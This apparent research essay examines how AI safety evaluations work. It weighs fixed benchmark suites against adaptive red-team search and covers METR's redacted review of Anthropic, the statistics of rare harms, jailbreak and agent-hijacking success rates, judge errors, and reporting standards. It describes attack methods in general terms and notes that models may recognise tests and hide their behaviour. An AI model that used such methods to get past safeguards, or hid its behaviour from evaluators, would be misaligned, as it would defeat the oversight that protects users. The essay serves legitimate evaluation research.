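The reply works only if passing a benchmark never removes the duty to keep looking for weaknesses. The code of practice's exemption for "similarly safe" models is weak here because benchmark scores can help a developer skip external evaluation. A new model might match an older one on every benchmark and still have a dangerous weakness that an outside tester would have found. Regulators could keep the benchmark comparison but require at least a short open-ended test before granting the exemption.

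### What outsiders can't verify about Anthropic

Even a well-informed assessor may be unable to give readers a result they can check. For its November assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented".

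Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but it reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see what kinds of evidence are missing but can't check whether that evidence supports METR's judgement.

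Outsiders can do very little of the checking described above. They can't recalculate figures from redacted data or rerun models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz points out that including recent internal models raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate, so part of the result depends on models that outsiders can't test. Outsiders could study public models with new benchmarks, but this would not show what happens inside the company.

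Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR relied on documents and conversations with staff, and neither ran the unreleased models nor asked to. On that account, METR could examine Anthropic's benchmark results but didn't rerun them. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

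Anthropic's public and private reports differ in ways that show why access still matters. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the estimated speed-up was so close to two.

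Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since details of what speeds up AI research could help competitors. Less sensitive subjects seem to allow more openness. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, states that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted except where noted.

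A review with few redactions isn't necessarily thorough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing, although it could have vetoed publication. But they describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. METR's heavily redacted assessment drew on far more evidence.

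When readers can't check the evidence, they have to rely on the assessor's independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. That gives any assessor in its position a reason to be cautious about such criticism.

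A second assessor with the same access would help, especially since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It could work from the same records without seeing METR's conclusions, and publish only its estimate and any disagreement. Mowshowitz goes further and supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Either approach would let someone else examine the evidence without revealing it to competitors. A government or court-appointed assessor would also depend less on Anthropic's goodwill for access to the next model.

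## What adaptive search finds that a fixed suite misses

A complete record lets an auditor confirm that a model passed every task in a suite, but it doesn't show how the model would behave on other tasks. Fixed suites are most misleading when a model passes every task and people take that as proof of safety.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. A failure rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 failures in every million uses.

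Kaur calculates how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. The calculation compares a model with an elevated harm rate p to an acceptable model with half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result from the first model divided by its probability from the second. For n prompts it is

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

The evaluator multiplies the earlier odds of elevated risk by Λ to get the new odds. If p is 1%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by about 0.995, so 138 of them halve the odds. An evaluator who began with even odds would then put the probability of elevated risk at one third.

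Rarer harms need many more prompts, because each clean answer was likely from either model.

| Elevated harm rate | Clean prompts to halve the odds | Clean prompts to cut the odds 100-fold | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

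The 100-fold standard suits a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is safe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, which is enough to meet this standard for harms that occur 1 time in 100 but not for rarer ones.

Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most that anyone could feasibly run. Under that limit, a clean result can't halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The limit is debatable, since 100,000 runs would cost $1 million at the $10 per attempt that AISI paid for its hacking tasks, but far less for short chat questions. Still, a budget ten times larger lowers that threshold only tenfold, so some harms will remain too rare to test for this way.

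The same formula supports using fixed suites for common harms. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, cuts the odds of a 1% harm rate about 14-fold.

### Prompts that are not independent

These numbers assume that the prompts are roughly independent, but suites often contain many prompts written from one template, whose results are correlated. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. If all 300 pass, the true failure rate could then be as high as about 3%, instead of 1%.

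Several responses to one prompt are also related. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, for which Anthropic reported harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is what matters to users.

The prompts also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Without reason to think that benchmark prompts and real questions produce similar failure rates, even a million benchmark trials without a failure would set no upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. The comparison didn't include requests from real attackers, which may be more like the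 benchmark prompts.

Testing each prompt once can miss failures even on the prompts in the suite. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. The increase came from repetition and random sampling, with no adaptation.

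Some of the 74% could also come from grader errors. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, it will raise a false alarm on 63% of requests when each gets 10,000 responses. But the same grader flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate on that model can't be much above 2 in 100,000. If it is about as accurate on Llama's responses, most of the 74% reflects harmful responses.

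Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the requests without trying to get around safeguards. For one request, the worst of 25 rewordings raised Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A suite containing only the original wording would almost certainly miss this problem, even if the evaluator ran it thousands of times.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

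Very rare failures can still matter. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times daily. Kaur's limit would change if adaptive methods could find such failures with far fewer trials, and Kaur considers this the most important open question about the result.

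Angell and colleagues reduced the number of trials by sampling from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered copy. This method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

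Liu and colleagues instead adapt the sampling while the model is writing. At regular intervals, they drop some of the unfinished responses that look harmless and continue several copies of those that seem to be becoming harmful. They weight the results to correct for the copying, so the estimate is right on average. On a small story-writing model with a harm rate of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. A version that judged unfinished responses less well was less than half as efficient as plain sampling. Even with the best version, estimates from 14,336 responses had a standard deviation of 2 in 100,000, which is larger than the harm rate itself.

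For rarer events, the choice of method can determine whether an estimate is too low or too high. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied event rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in models with one to four layers. Methods that searched for inputs causing the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that worked with the model's internal activity avoided these zeros but tended to overestimate the rate. An evaluator could easily misread a zero from a failed search as evidence of safety.

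If a 20-fold reduction carried over to Kaur's setting, the 92,097 prompts in the table would fall to about 4,600. That would make some infeasible tests practical, but only for evaluators with access to the model's internals. These methods also estimate risk only for prompts or a range of inputs that the evaluator has already specified.

### Separating safe models from unsafe ones

Kaur's second result is about how much an evaluator can learn from an adaptive search. Let q₁ be the chance that the search elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it elicits harm from an acceptable one. If the search finds nothing, the evaluator multiplies the odds of elevated risk by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If it elicits harm, the evaluator multiplies them by q₁/q₀.

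| Success against an unsafe model (q₁) | Success against an acceptable model (q₀) | Multiplier if the search finds nothing | Multiplier if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

The success rates are illustrative. In the last row, the evaluator learns nothing about which kind of model they are testing, whatever the outcome. In the first row, one search that finds nothing provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in every row, so it can't distinguish the three searches on its own.

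In adaptive search, each trial is a whole search. A tester who sends 100 messages, each depending on the previous answer, has completed one trial, not 100. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed and no knowledge of the first.

To estimate q₁, evaluators can run the search on a model known to be capable of the harm. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the search's success rate against them. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. A search may work less well on a model that recognises the test and hides its behaviour, which would make finding nothing weaker evidence than the formula implies.

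CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to take control of agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, so knowing that a model was broken doesn't help a buyer choose between them. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, so it is much more informative.

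### Adaptation, more attempts or a looser grader

An adaptive search may find more failures than a fixed suite because it uses earlier answers to choose what to try next. The difference may also come from more attempts, better starting prompts or a grader that counts more answers as failures.

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) isolated the effect of adaptation by comparing ways of choosing which trials to examine from the same set of recorded trials. The set contained 824 trials of an agent running on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, covering 70 airline customer-service scenarios. Every method had the same number of attempts and the same grader. Each failure scored between 1 and 5 points depending on its consequences.

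With 50 trials, the best adaptive method collected 215.4 points, 3.5 times the 62.2 collected by spreading trials evenly. An adaptive method that followed only observed failures and ignored the consequences collected 166.2, so learning from results accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The advantage over spreading trials evenly shrank to 1.2 times at 700 trials, when both methods had examined most of the data.

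However, the points include repeated failures of the same scenario. The even spread covered 50 different scenarios, while the adaptive methods gained points by returning to scenarios that had already failed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adaptive methods collect more failures, but not that they find more kinds of failure.

Wei and colleagues counted the distinct failures that different methods found in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. Their automated search found 47, compared with 23 for another automated attacker, 18 for stored templates, 12 for human experts and 5 for random prompts. Each method had the same number of queries and the same scoring criteria, so extra attempts or looser grading probably don't explain the difference.

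Adaptation probably explains only a minority of the gain over templates. Without the step that rewrites prompts in response to earlier results, the system found 35 failures in one of the paper's tables and 42 in another, although the configurations appear identical. That step therefore accounts for either 12 or 5 of the 29 extra failures. Removing the hand-picked starting prompts reduced the count more, to 28 failures.

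### What CART compared

*CART* reports a larger comparison on seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the main experiments, Claude wrote the probes and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers. The Microsoft team allowed 1,000 rounds for each of two collections of text cases and 3,200 rounds for tests of agents with simulated tools. As a baseline, the team sent the stored prompts unchanged and used the same judge.

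Adaptive search produced a higher failure rate than the stored prompts for every target with a baseline. The difference was largest for agents, where the stored prompts produced almost no failures. Another experiment used Kimi K2.6 as the target and tried all 49 combinations of seven probe writers and seven judges. Failure rates ranged from 8.1% to 77.0% with adaptive search, compared with 0% to 5.5% with the stored prompts.

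These are rates per attempt, so making more attempts does not raise them directly. But a longer search has more time to find a weak area and keep probing it. In one run, two thirds of the probes after an initial survey went to the two weakest categories. An evaluator who sent more stored prompts from weak categories would also record a higher failure rate, without discovering anything new.

**A looser grader** can't easily explain the whole gap, because all seven judges found few failures when they scored the stored prompts. But they may have applied a different standard to the new probes, since the model that wrote each probe also wrote the expected safe behaviour. With GPT-5.5 writing the probes, the failure rate was 27.7% when Claude judged and 77.0% when Gemini did, but the two runs used different probes because the judges' verdicts guided the search.

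Six other models reviewed 282 verdicts and agreed with the original pass or fail in 98.9% of their reviews. This is reassuring, but all the verdicts came from a run in which Kimi wrote the probes, responded to them and judged the responses, and the failure rate in that run was 17.5%. The review therefore doesn't establish whether the much higher failure rates are reliable.

**Better prompt writing** is the hardest explanation to rule out for the results in *CART*. No experiment had a strong model rewrite the stored prompts without seeing earlier results. The choice of probe writer accounted for 74% of the variation between the 49 combinations, and the choice of judge for 6%. GPT-5.5 averaged 57.8% as probe writer, while no other model averaged more than 26%. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't isolate the effect of each component, and it gives no confidence intervals.

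The fixed suite's stored prompts also exposed failures that adaptive search missed. In the category that tests whether a model uses tools only within its authority, four of the seven models had an average risk of zero under adaptive search but a small positive risk with the stored prompts.

### The agent-hijacking exercise

An older exercise offers clearer evidence that tailoring attacks to a model matters. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports tests on agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets somebody else's agent to carry out a harmful task. Testers from the American and British institutes developed new attacks against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public test framework, and kept others aside for measurement.

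On the held-out tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. A hijacking counted as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's task, so looser grading is unlikely to explain the gain. The testers may have tried many attacks before finding a good one, but they hadn't used the held-out tasks to develop it, so luck in choosing the strongest is unlikely to account for a 70-point difference.

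CAISI separately measured the effect of repetition and found that the average success rate on five harmful tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success on every task, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%, so the tasks must have differed greatly in difficulty.

These figures describe a model from 2024 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. They also show how search and fixed testing can be combined. Testers needed search to discover the new attack, then measured its 81% success rate on tasks they had set aside.

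Adaptation can also be less effective than making independent attempts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacker model that learned from its failures succeeded less often, given the same number of turns.

### Which questions need search

Evaluators need adaptive search when the person trying to cause a failure will also adapt. A thief who can't get an agent to reveal customer data will try another approach, so resisting last year's attacks is weak evidence that the data are safe. Similarly, a new defence may stop every stored attack but fail against one designed to defeat it. Search is also useful when evaluators don't know what failures to test for, since a single reproducible example proves that a failure is possible.

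To estimate how often ordinary customers will encounter a common failure, evaluators should instead take a random sample of customers' questions. Search is also unnecessary for comparing two models on known tasks or checking whether an old failure has returned after an update. For rare failures on known prompts, evaluators should first try repeated sampling, using the more efficient estimation methods if they can access the model's internals.

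The hardest claim to support is that no attack will work, and neither a clean result on a fixed suite nor a failed search can prove it. A failed search is strong evidence only if the evaluator has shown that the same search usually succeeds against unsafe models and usually fails against acceptable ones.

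## Reporting adaptive results so that others can check and compare them

When an evaluator reports that a search made a model fail, a second team may want to check whether the failure happened, whether the same search would find such failures again, and whether the conclusion about the model is right. Each check needs different records, and a result can pass one and fail another.

### Replaying a failure, rerunning a search and testing a conclusion

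A single failure is the easiest result to check if the evaluator saved the transcript. Anyone with access can read it and decide whether the model did what the evaluator claims. A second team can also replay the conversation, and it should send the model's earlier replies along with the tester's messages so that the model regenerates only the last reply. If the model regenerated every reply, an early change could mean that the tester's later messages no longer make sense.

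Even an exact replay may not reproduce the failure. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that changing only the random seed could switch a model between refusing and complying. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. If a failure occurs in 2% of replays, there is a 36% chance that it won't occur in any of 50 replays. The first team should therefore report how often the failure recurred, for example 3 times in 200 replays.

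The search procedure is the hardest of the three to reproduce because its results depend on chance, the attacking model and the software that runs the attacks. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which language models tried to break into the same computer system. In 100 runs, GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths and fully exploited the system 56% of the time. Gemini Flash-Lite did so 85% of the time, so a team that swapped one attacker for the other would see a 29-point change even though the target stayed the same. The software also didn't retry when Claude's servers were overloaded, which lowered Claude's completion rate for reasons unrelated to its skill.

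The target can change too. A developer who learns of a failure will usually try to fix it, and the reported attack may then stop working. Others can tell a successful repair from a mistaken report only by testing a stored copy of the old model. If the attackers are people, nobody can repeat their search exactly. The evaluator can describe their experience, instructions and working hours, but a second group will have different ideas, and the original group already knows what worked.

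Safety concerns can also prevent others from rerunning a test, because a full description of a working attack helps real attackers. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion to the NAAIMES guide, suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer who has to fix the problem. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They withhold the attack prompts, templates and code, but keep the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

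Results from an automated, publicly described procedure can reproduce fairly well. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code. The new success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, so the published rates were not inflated overall. But results for individual attacks ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher, with an average absolute difference of 5.7 points. Implementation alone could therefore account for a ten-point difference between attacks from two papers.

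A conclusion can still hold even if nobody can rerun the search behind it. The claim that an assistant can be made to pay out too much needs only one confirmed failure, and a completely different search could confirm it. The claim that one assistant is easier to trick than another is much harder to support, because it depends on comparing failure rates.

### What an attack success rate measures

The "attack success rate" is often the share of goals that the attacker reached, although the name suggests the share of attempts that succeeded. Each goal may have had one attempt or several hundred.

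In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues set two conditions for comparing such rates. The quantities the rates are meant to measure must be comparable ("conceptual coherence"), and each rate must validly measure its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% on the old drug survive for three, the new drug may be no better, no matter how many patients took part.

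An evaluator has to specify five things to make clear what a rate measures. The goals are harmful requests that represent the wider range an attacker might make. The conditions are what the attacker knows, can use and can spend. The success criteria define which responses count as harmful, and the judge is the person or program that applies those criteria, sometimes wrongly. The aggregation rule turns the verdicts on individual attempts into a verdict on each goal.

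Two attacks can have very different success rates because their results were aggregated differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study by Huang and colleagues in which an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and another, GCG, on 31%. Generation Exploitation varied the model's sampling settings, collected 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge. GCG got one response per request. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

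To find out how much the sampling settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models. They used 100 harmful requests and 49 settings, and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. When they counted a request as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose with temperature.

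The per-request results explain the difference. At higher temperatures, the chance of success on each attempt fell for many requests but rose from almost zero to a small chance for others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average. But a small chance per attempt becomes a large one over 49 attempts, so more requests succeeded at least once.

Repeating an unmodified request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at temperature 2, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 attacks on the same model, also with about 50 attempts per request, the best attack succeeded on 88% of requests and most of the others on less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their results aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone proposing a new attack should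 show that it succeeds more often than repeating the unmodified request for the same number of attempts.

### From 2% to 64%

Suppose that an attack has a 2% chance of success on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K, so 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64.

Two teams could correctly report success rates of 2% and 64% for the same attack on the same model.

A reader can't always convert one figure into the other, because the formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Suppose a fifth of the requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the rest never succeed. The average chance per attempt is still 2%, but after 50 attempts on each request, the attacker has succeeded on only about 20% of them. The formula also doesn't describe an adaptive search, where later attempts may be better than earlier ones.

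Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with unequal chances by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the chances of success across requests. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeed within n attempts, the share for a larger number N is roughly

S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α.

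The exponent α comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 76% should succeed within 1,000. In their experiments, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method. The method assumes independent attempts, so it suits repeated sampling better than a search that learns from earlier attempts.

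Changing the budget can also change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues found that an attack based on random changes to the text did worse than ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini with one attempt, but better with 15. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal on the open-weight model Vicuna. An attack that rewrites requests led DeepInception, which wraps them in fictional scenes, by 32 points, but trailed it by 50 when each was limited to five responses per request. The limited comparison also ran the rewriting attack with one search instead of five in parallel, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

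### Errors by the judge

Even when two rates refer to the same quantity, the judge can distort them differently. Let α now be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is

reported rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The reported rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge recognises 90% of real successes on one model and wrongly flags 30% of failures, while the figures for the other model are 76% and 16%. An evaluator who knows these error rates can recover the true rate:

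α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the first model this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50%, and for the second (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 50%. Neither the judge's overall accuracy nor its error rates averaged over both models would have been enough to calculate these figures.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under GCG attack. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A classifier from the HarmBench test suite rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4% versus 1.9%), though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation tool gave the opposite ranking (3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3). A human reader found little difference (4.2% and 5.0%).

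The HarmBench classifier missed many harmful answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news and reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged Llama 3's refusals when they mentioned bombs or weapons. One person wrote the reference labels, so they are not a perfect standard either. Large differences were much more reliable than small ones. With all eight judges, directly disabling a model's refusal mechanism scored between 58 and 91 points higher than GCG.

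Some disagreements come from the definition of harm, and more accurate judges wouldn't remove them. A judge may score whether the model complied or whether the response could cause harm. If a model answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke, it has complied but probably caused no harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

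The goals can be faulty too. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden political requests from one study against OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to count a failed attack as a success. An adaptive search that uses the judge's verdicts as feedback may make this worse by steering towards responses that the judge misclassifies. In an extreme example from Nguyen and colleagues, attacks that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model with detailed criteria. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses selected for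 review had only translated the request back into English.

### A reporting standard for adaptive search

Reporting the following items would let readers interpret a result and let a second team try to repeat the search. The example is an invented test of a shop assistant that should refuse refunds above a limit.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The behaviour sought, and what the attacker knows, can access and can change | A customer without inside knowledge seeks a refund above the limit, using only the chat |
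| Search budget | Attempts, turns, tokens and working hours, including time spent developing the attack | Up to 50 conversations of 20 messages per campaign, after 30 hours of preparation |
| Stopping rule | What ends a campaign | The first excessive refund or the 50th conversation |
| Attacker and target versions | Exact models, hosts, prompts, tools, settings and active safeguards; for human testers, experience and instructions | A stored open-weight attacker and a dated snapshot of the assistant |
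| Independent campaigns | How many there were and what they shared | 20, with different random seeds and no shared memory |
| Judge and its error rate | The criterion, prompt, version and cutoff, with both kinds of error for each target | The payment log, which matched a manual check of 100 conversations |
| Results by budget | How many campaigns had succeeded after each number of attempts | 1 after one conversation, 4 after ten and 9 after fifty |
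| Unsuccessful searches | Every campaign that found nothing or that the tester abandoned | 11 found nothing; none abandoned |

The stopping rule matters because stopping each search at its first success inflates the reported success rate on average. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each campaign runs until it succeeds, then reports one divided by its number of attempts. The average of these reported rates will be about 8%. Readers can avoid this error by dividing total successes by total attempts across all campaigns, but only if the evaluator reports both totals.

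The number of campaigns determines how precise the result is. In the example, 9 of 20 campaigns succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval for the search's success rate runs from about 26% to 66%, even though the evaluator ran more than 600 conversations. If none of ten campaigns succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. If the evaluator reported only the nine successful campaigns, the search would seem to work every time.

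Ulurmak and Kurban propose six elements as the minimum for interpreting a safety test: which behaviours count as harmful, the attacker's access, the attempt budget and stopping rule, the judge and its treatment of refusals, the effect on harmless requests, and the target's version and settings. The first two make up the threat model in the table. Their list omits the attacker's version, the number of campaigns, the judge's error rate and the unsuccessful searches. These omissions matter most to someone who wants to repeat the search. Elsewhere, they recommend reporting results at attempt budgets chosen in advance.

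Their element on harmless requests is worth adding to the table whenever the evaluator compares models or defences. A shop assistant that refuses every refund would never give one to an attacker, but it would also fail customers who are entitled to one. The evaluator should therefore also report how many legitimate refund requests the assistant refused.

The closest published standard for reporting elicitation is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities but not red-teaming, and it is more specific than Ulurmak and Kurban about several of the same items. STREAM requires developers to identify the model versions and active safeguards, describe the prompts and tools, and report whether anyone checked an automated grader against people or another grader. Full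 credit also requires details such as sampling settings, resource limits and the level of agreement between graders.

STREAM also partly addresses the problem of secrecy. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Readers still can't repeat the test, but they no longer have to rely only on the developer's word. However, STREAM's checklist has no item for a stopping rule or for the number of searches that found nothing. A developer could therefore follow the checklist closely and report how much time its staff spent trying to get around a safeguard, without saying how many attempts failed.

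### The same demands on capability elicitation

Elicitation is also an adaptive search, because the evaluator tries prompts, tools and scaffolds and keeps whatever raises the score. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and notes that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A second team testing the same model may therefore find a better scaffold or miss the first team's best one.

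The items in the table carry over with small changes. The threat model becomes a description of whose results the evaluator wants to estimate, such as those of an ordinary user or a well-funded group of hackers. The search budget includes staff time as well as tokens. STREAM's example answer mentions six full-time researchers working for eight weeks, which lets a reader judge whether a low score followed a serious effort. Independent campaigns become separate teams that don't see each other's scaffolds. Few evaluators can afford that, but even one attempt by a second team would give some idea of how much the score depends on who did the work.

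Failed attempts are as important to report here as in an attack. NAAIMES asks evaluators to document what they changed at each step, why they changed it and how it affected the results. AISI's researchers share negative results internally so that colleagues don't repeat them. If an evaluator tried twelve scaffolds and eleven made no difference, the score is probably close to what that kind of effort can achieve, but if the twelfth was much better than the rest, trying more scaffolds might raise the score further.

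The aggregation problem also arises here. STREAM's example answer describes generating five responses to each question and keeping the highest-scoring one. That score may be a fair estimate for someone who can recognise the right answer among five, but it isn't comparable with another model's score from a single response.

Reporting results by budget is especially important for agents. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting a curve of performance against the token budget instead of a single score. On its hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If a curve is still rising when the test ends, the last score is only a lower bound. On the medical benchmark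 HealthBench, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

### How much of the gap reporting can close

An adaptive result can be almost as easy to audit as a score on a fixed suite if full transcripts are available and the judge's errors are known. An auditor can then regrade the conversations, recount the campaigns and recalculate the rate under a different definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs often lacked the detail for this.

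A second team can reproduce the rate when the attacker is a program. The evaluator can store an open-weight attacker, its code and its settings, and the second team can run new campaigns against the same target. But a precise estimate takes many campaigns, because each one provides only one result. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a search succeeds against one model 45% of the time and against another 25%, an evaluator needs about 85 campaigns per model. At up to 50 conversations each, that is as many as 4,250 conversations per model. The two searches can share goals but not probes, so the evaluator loses much of the precision that comes from comparing models task by task.

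Reporting can't make human testing repeatable, and it can't separate improvements in attacks from changes in models over several years. If the evaluator keeps the same attacker, the results over time show how well new models resist an ageing method that their developers may have trained against. If the evaluator updates the attacker, a rising success rate could mean weaker models or better attacks. Rerunning the new attacker on stored copies of old models would separate the two, but old closed models are often no longer available.

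An evaluator can make results comparable again by freezing the attacks, as Maple and colleagues did. They applied the same set of known techniques to eight open-weight models, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, possibly because they recognised the form of the attack and refused for that reason. An adaptive attacker could have noticed the refusals and tried a different form, which a frozen set does not allow.

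## Combining a fixed core with adaptive probing

Evaluators can join a fixed suite and adaptive search in four main ways, which differ in what they keep comparable.

### A fixed core and a separate probe

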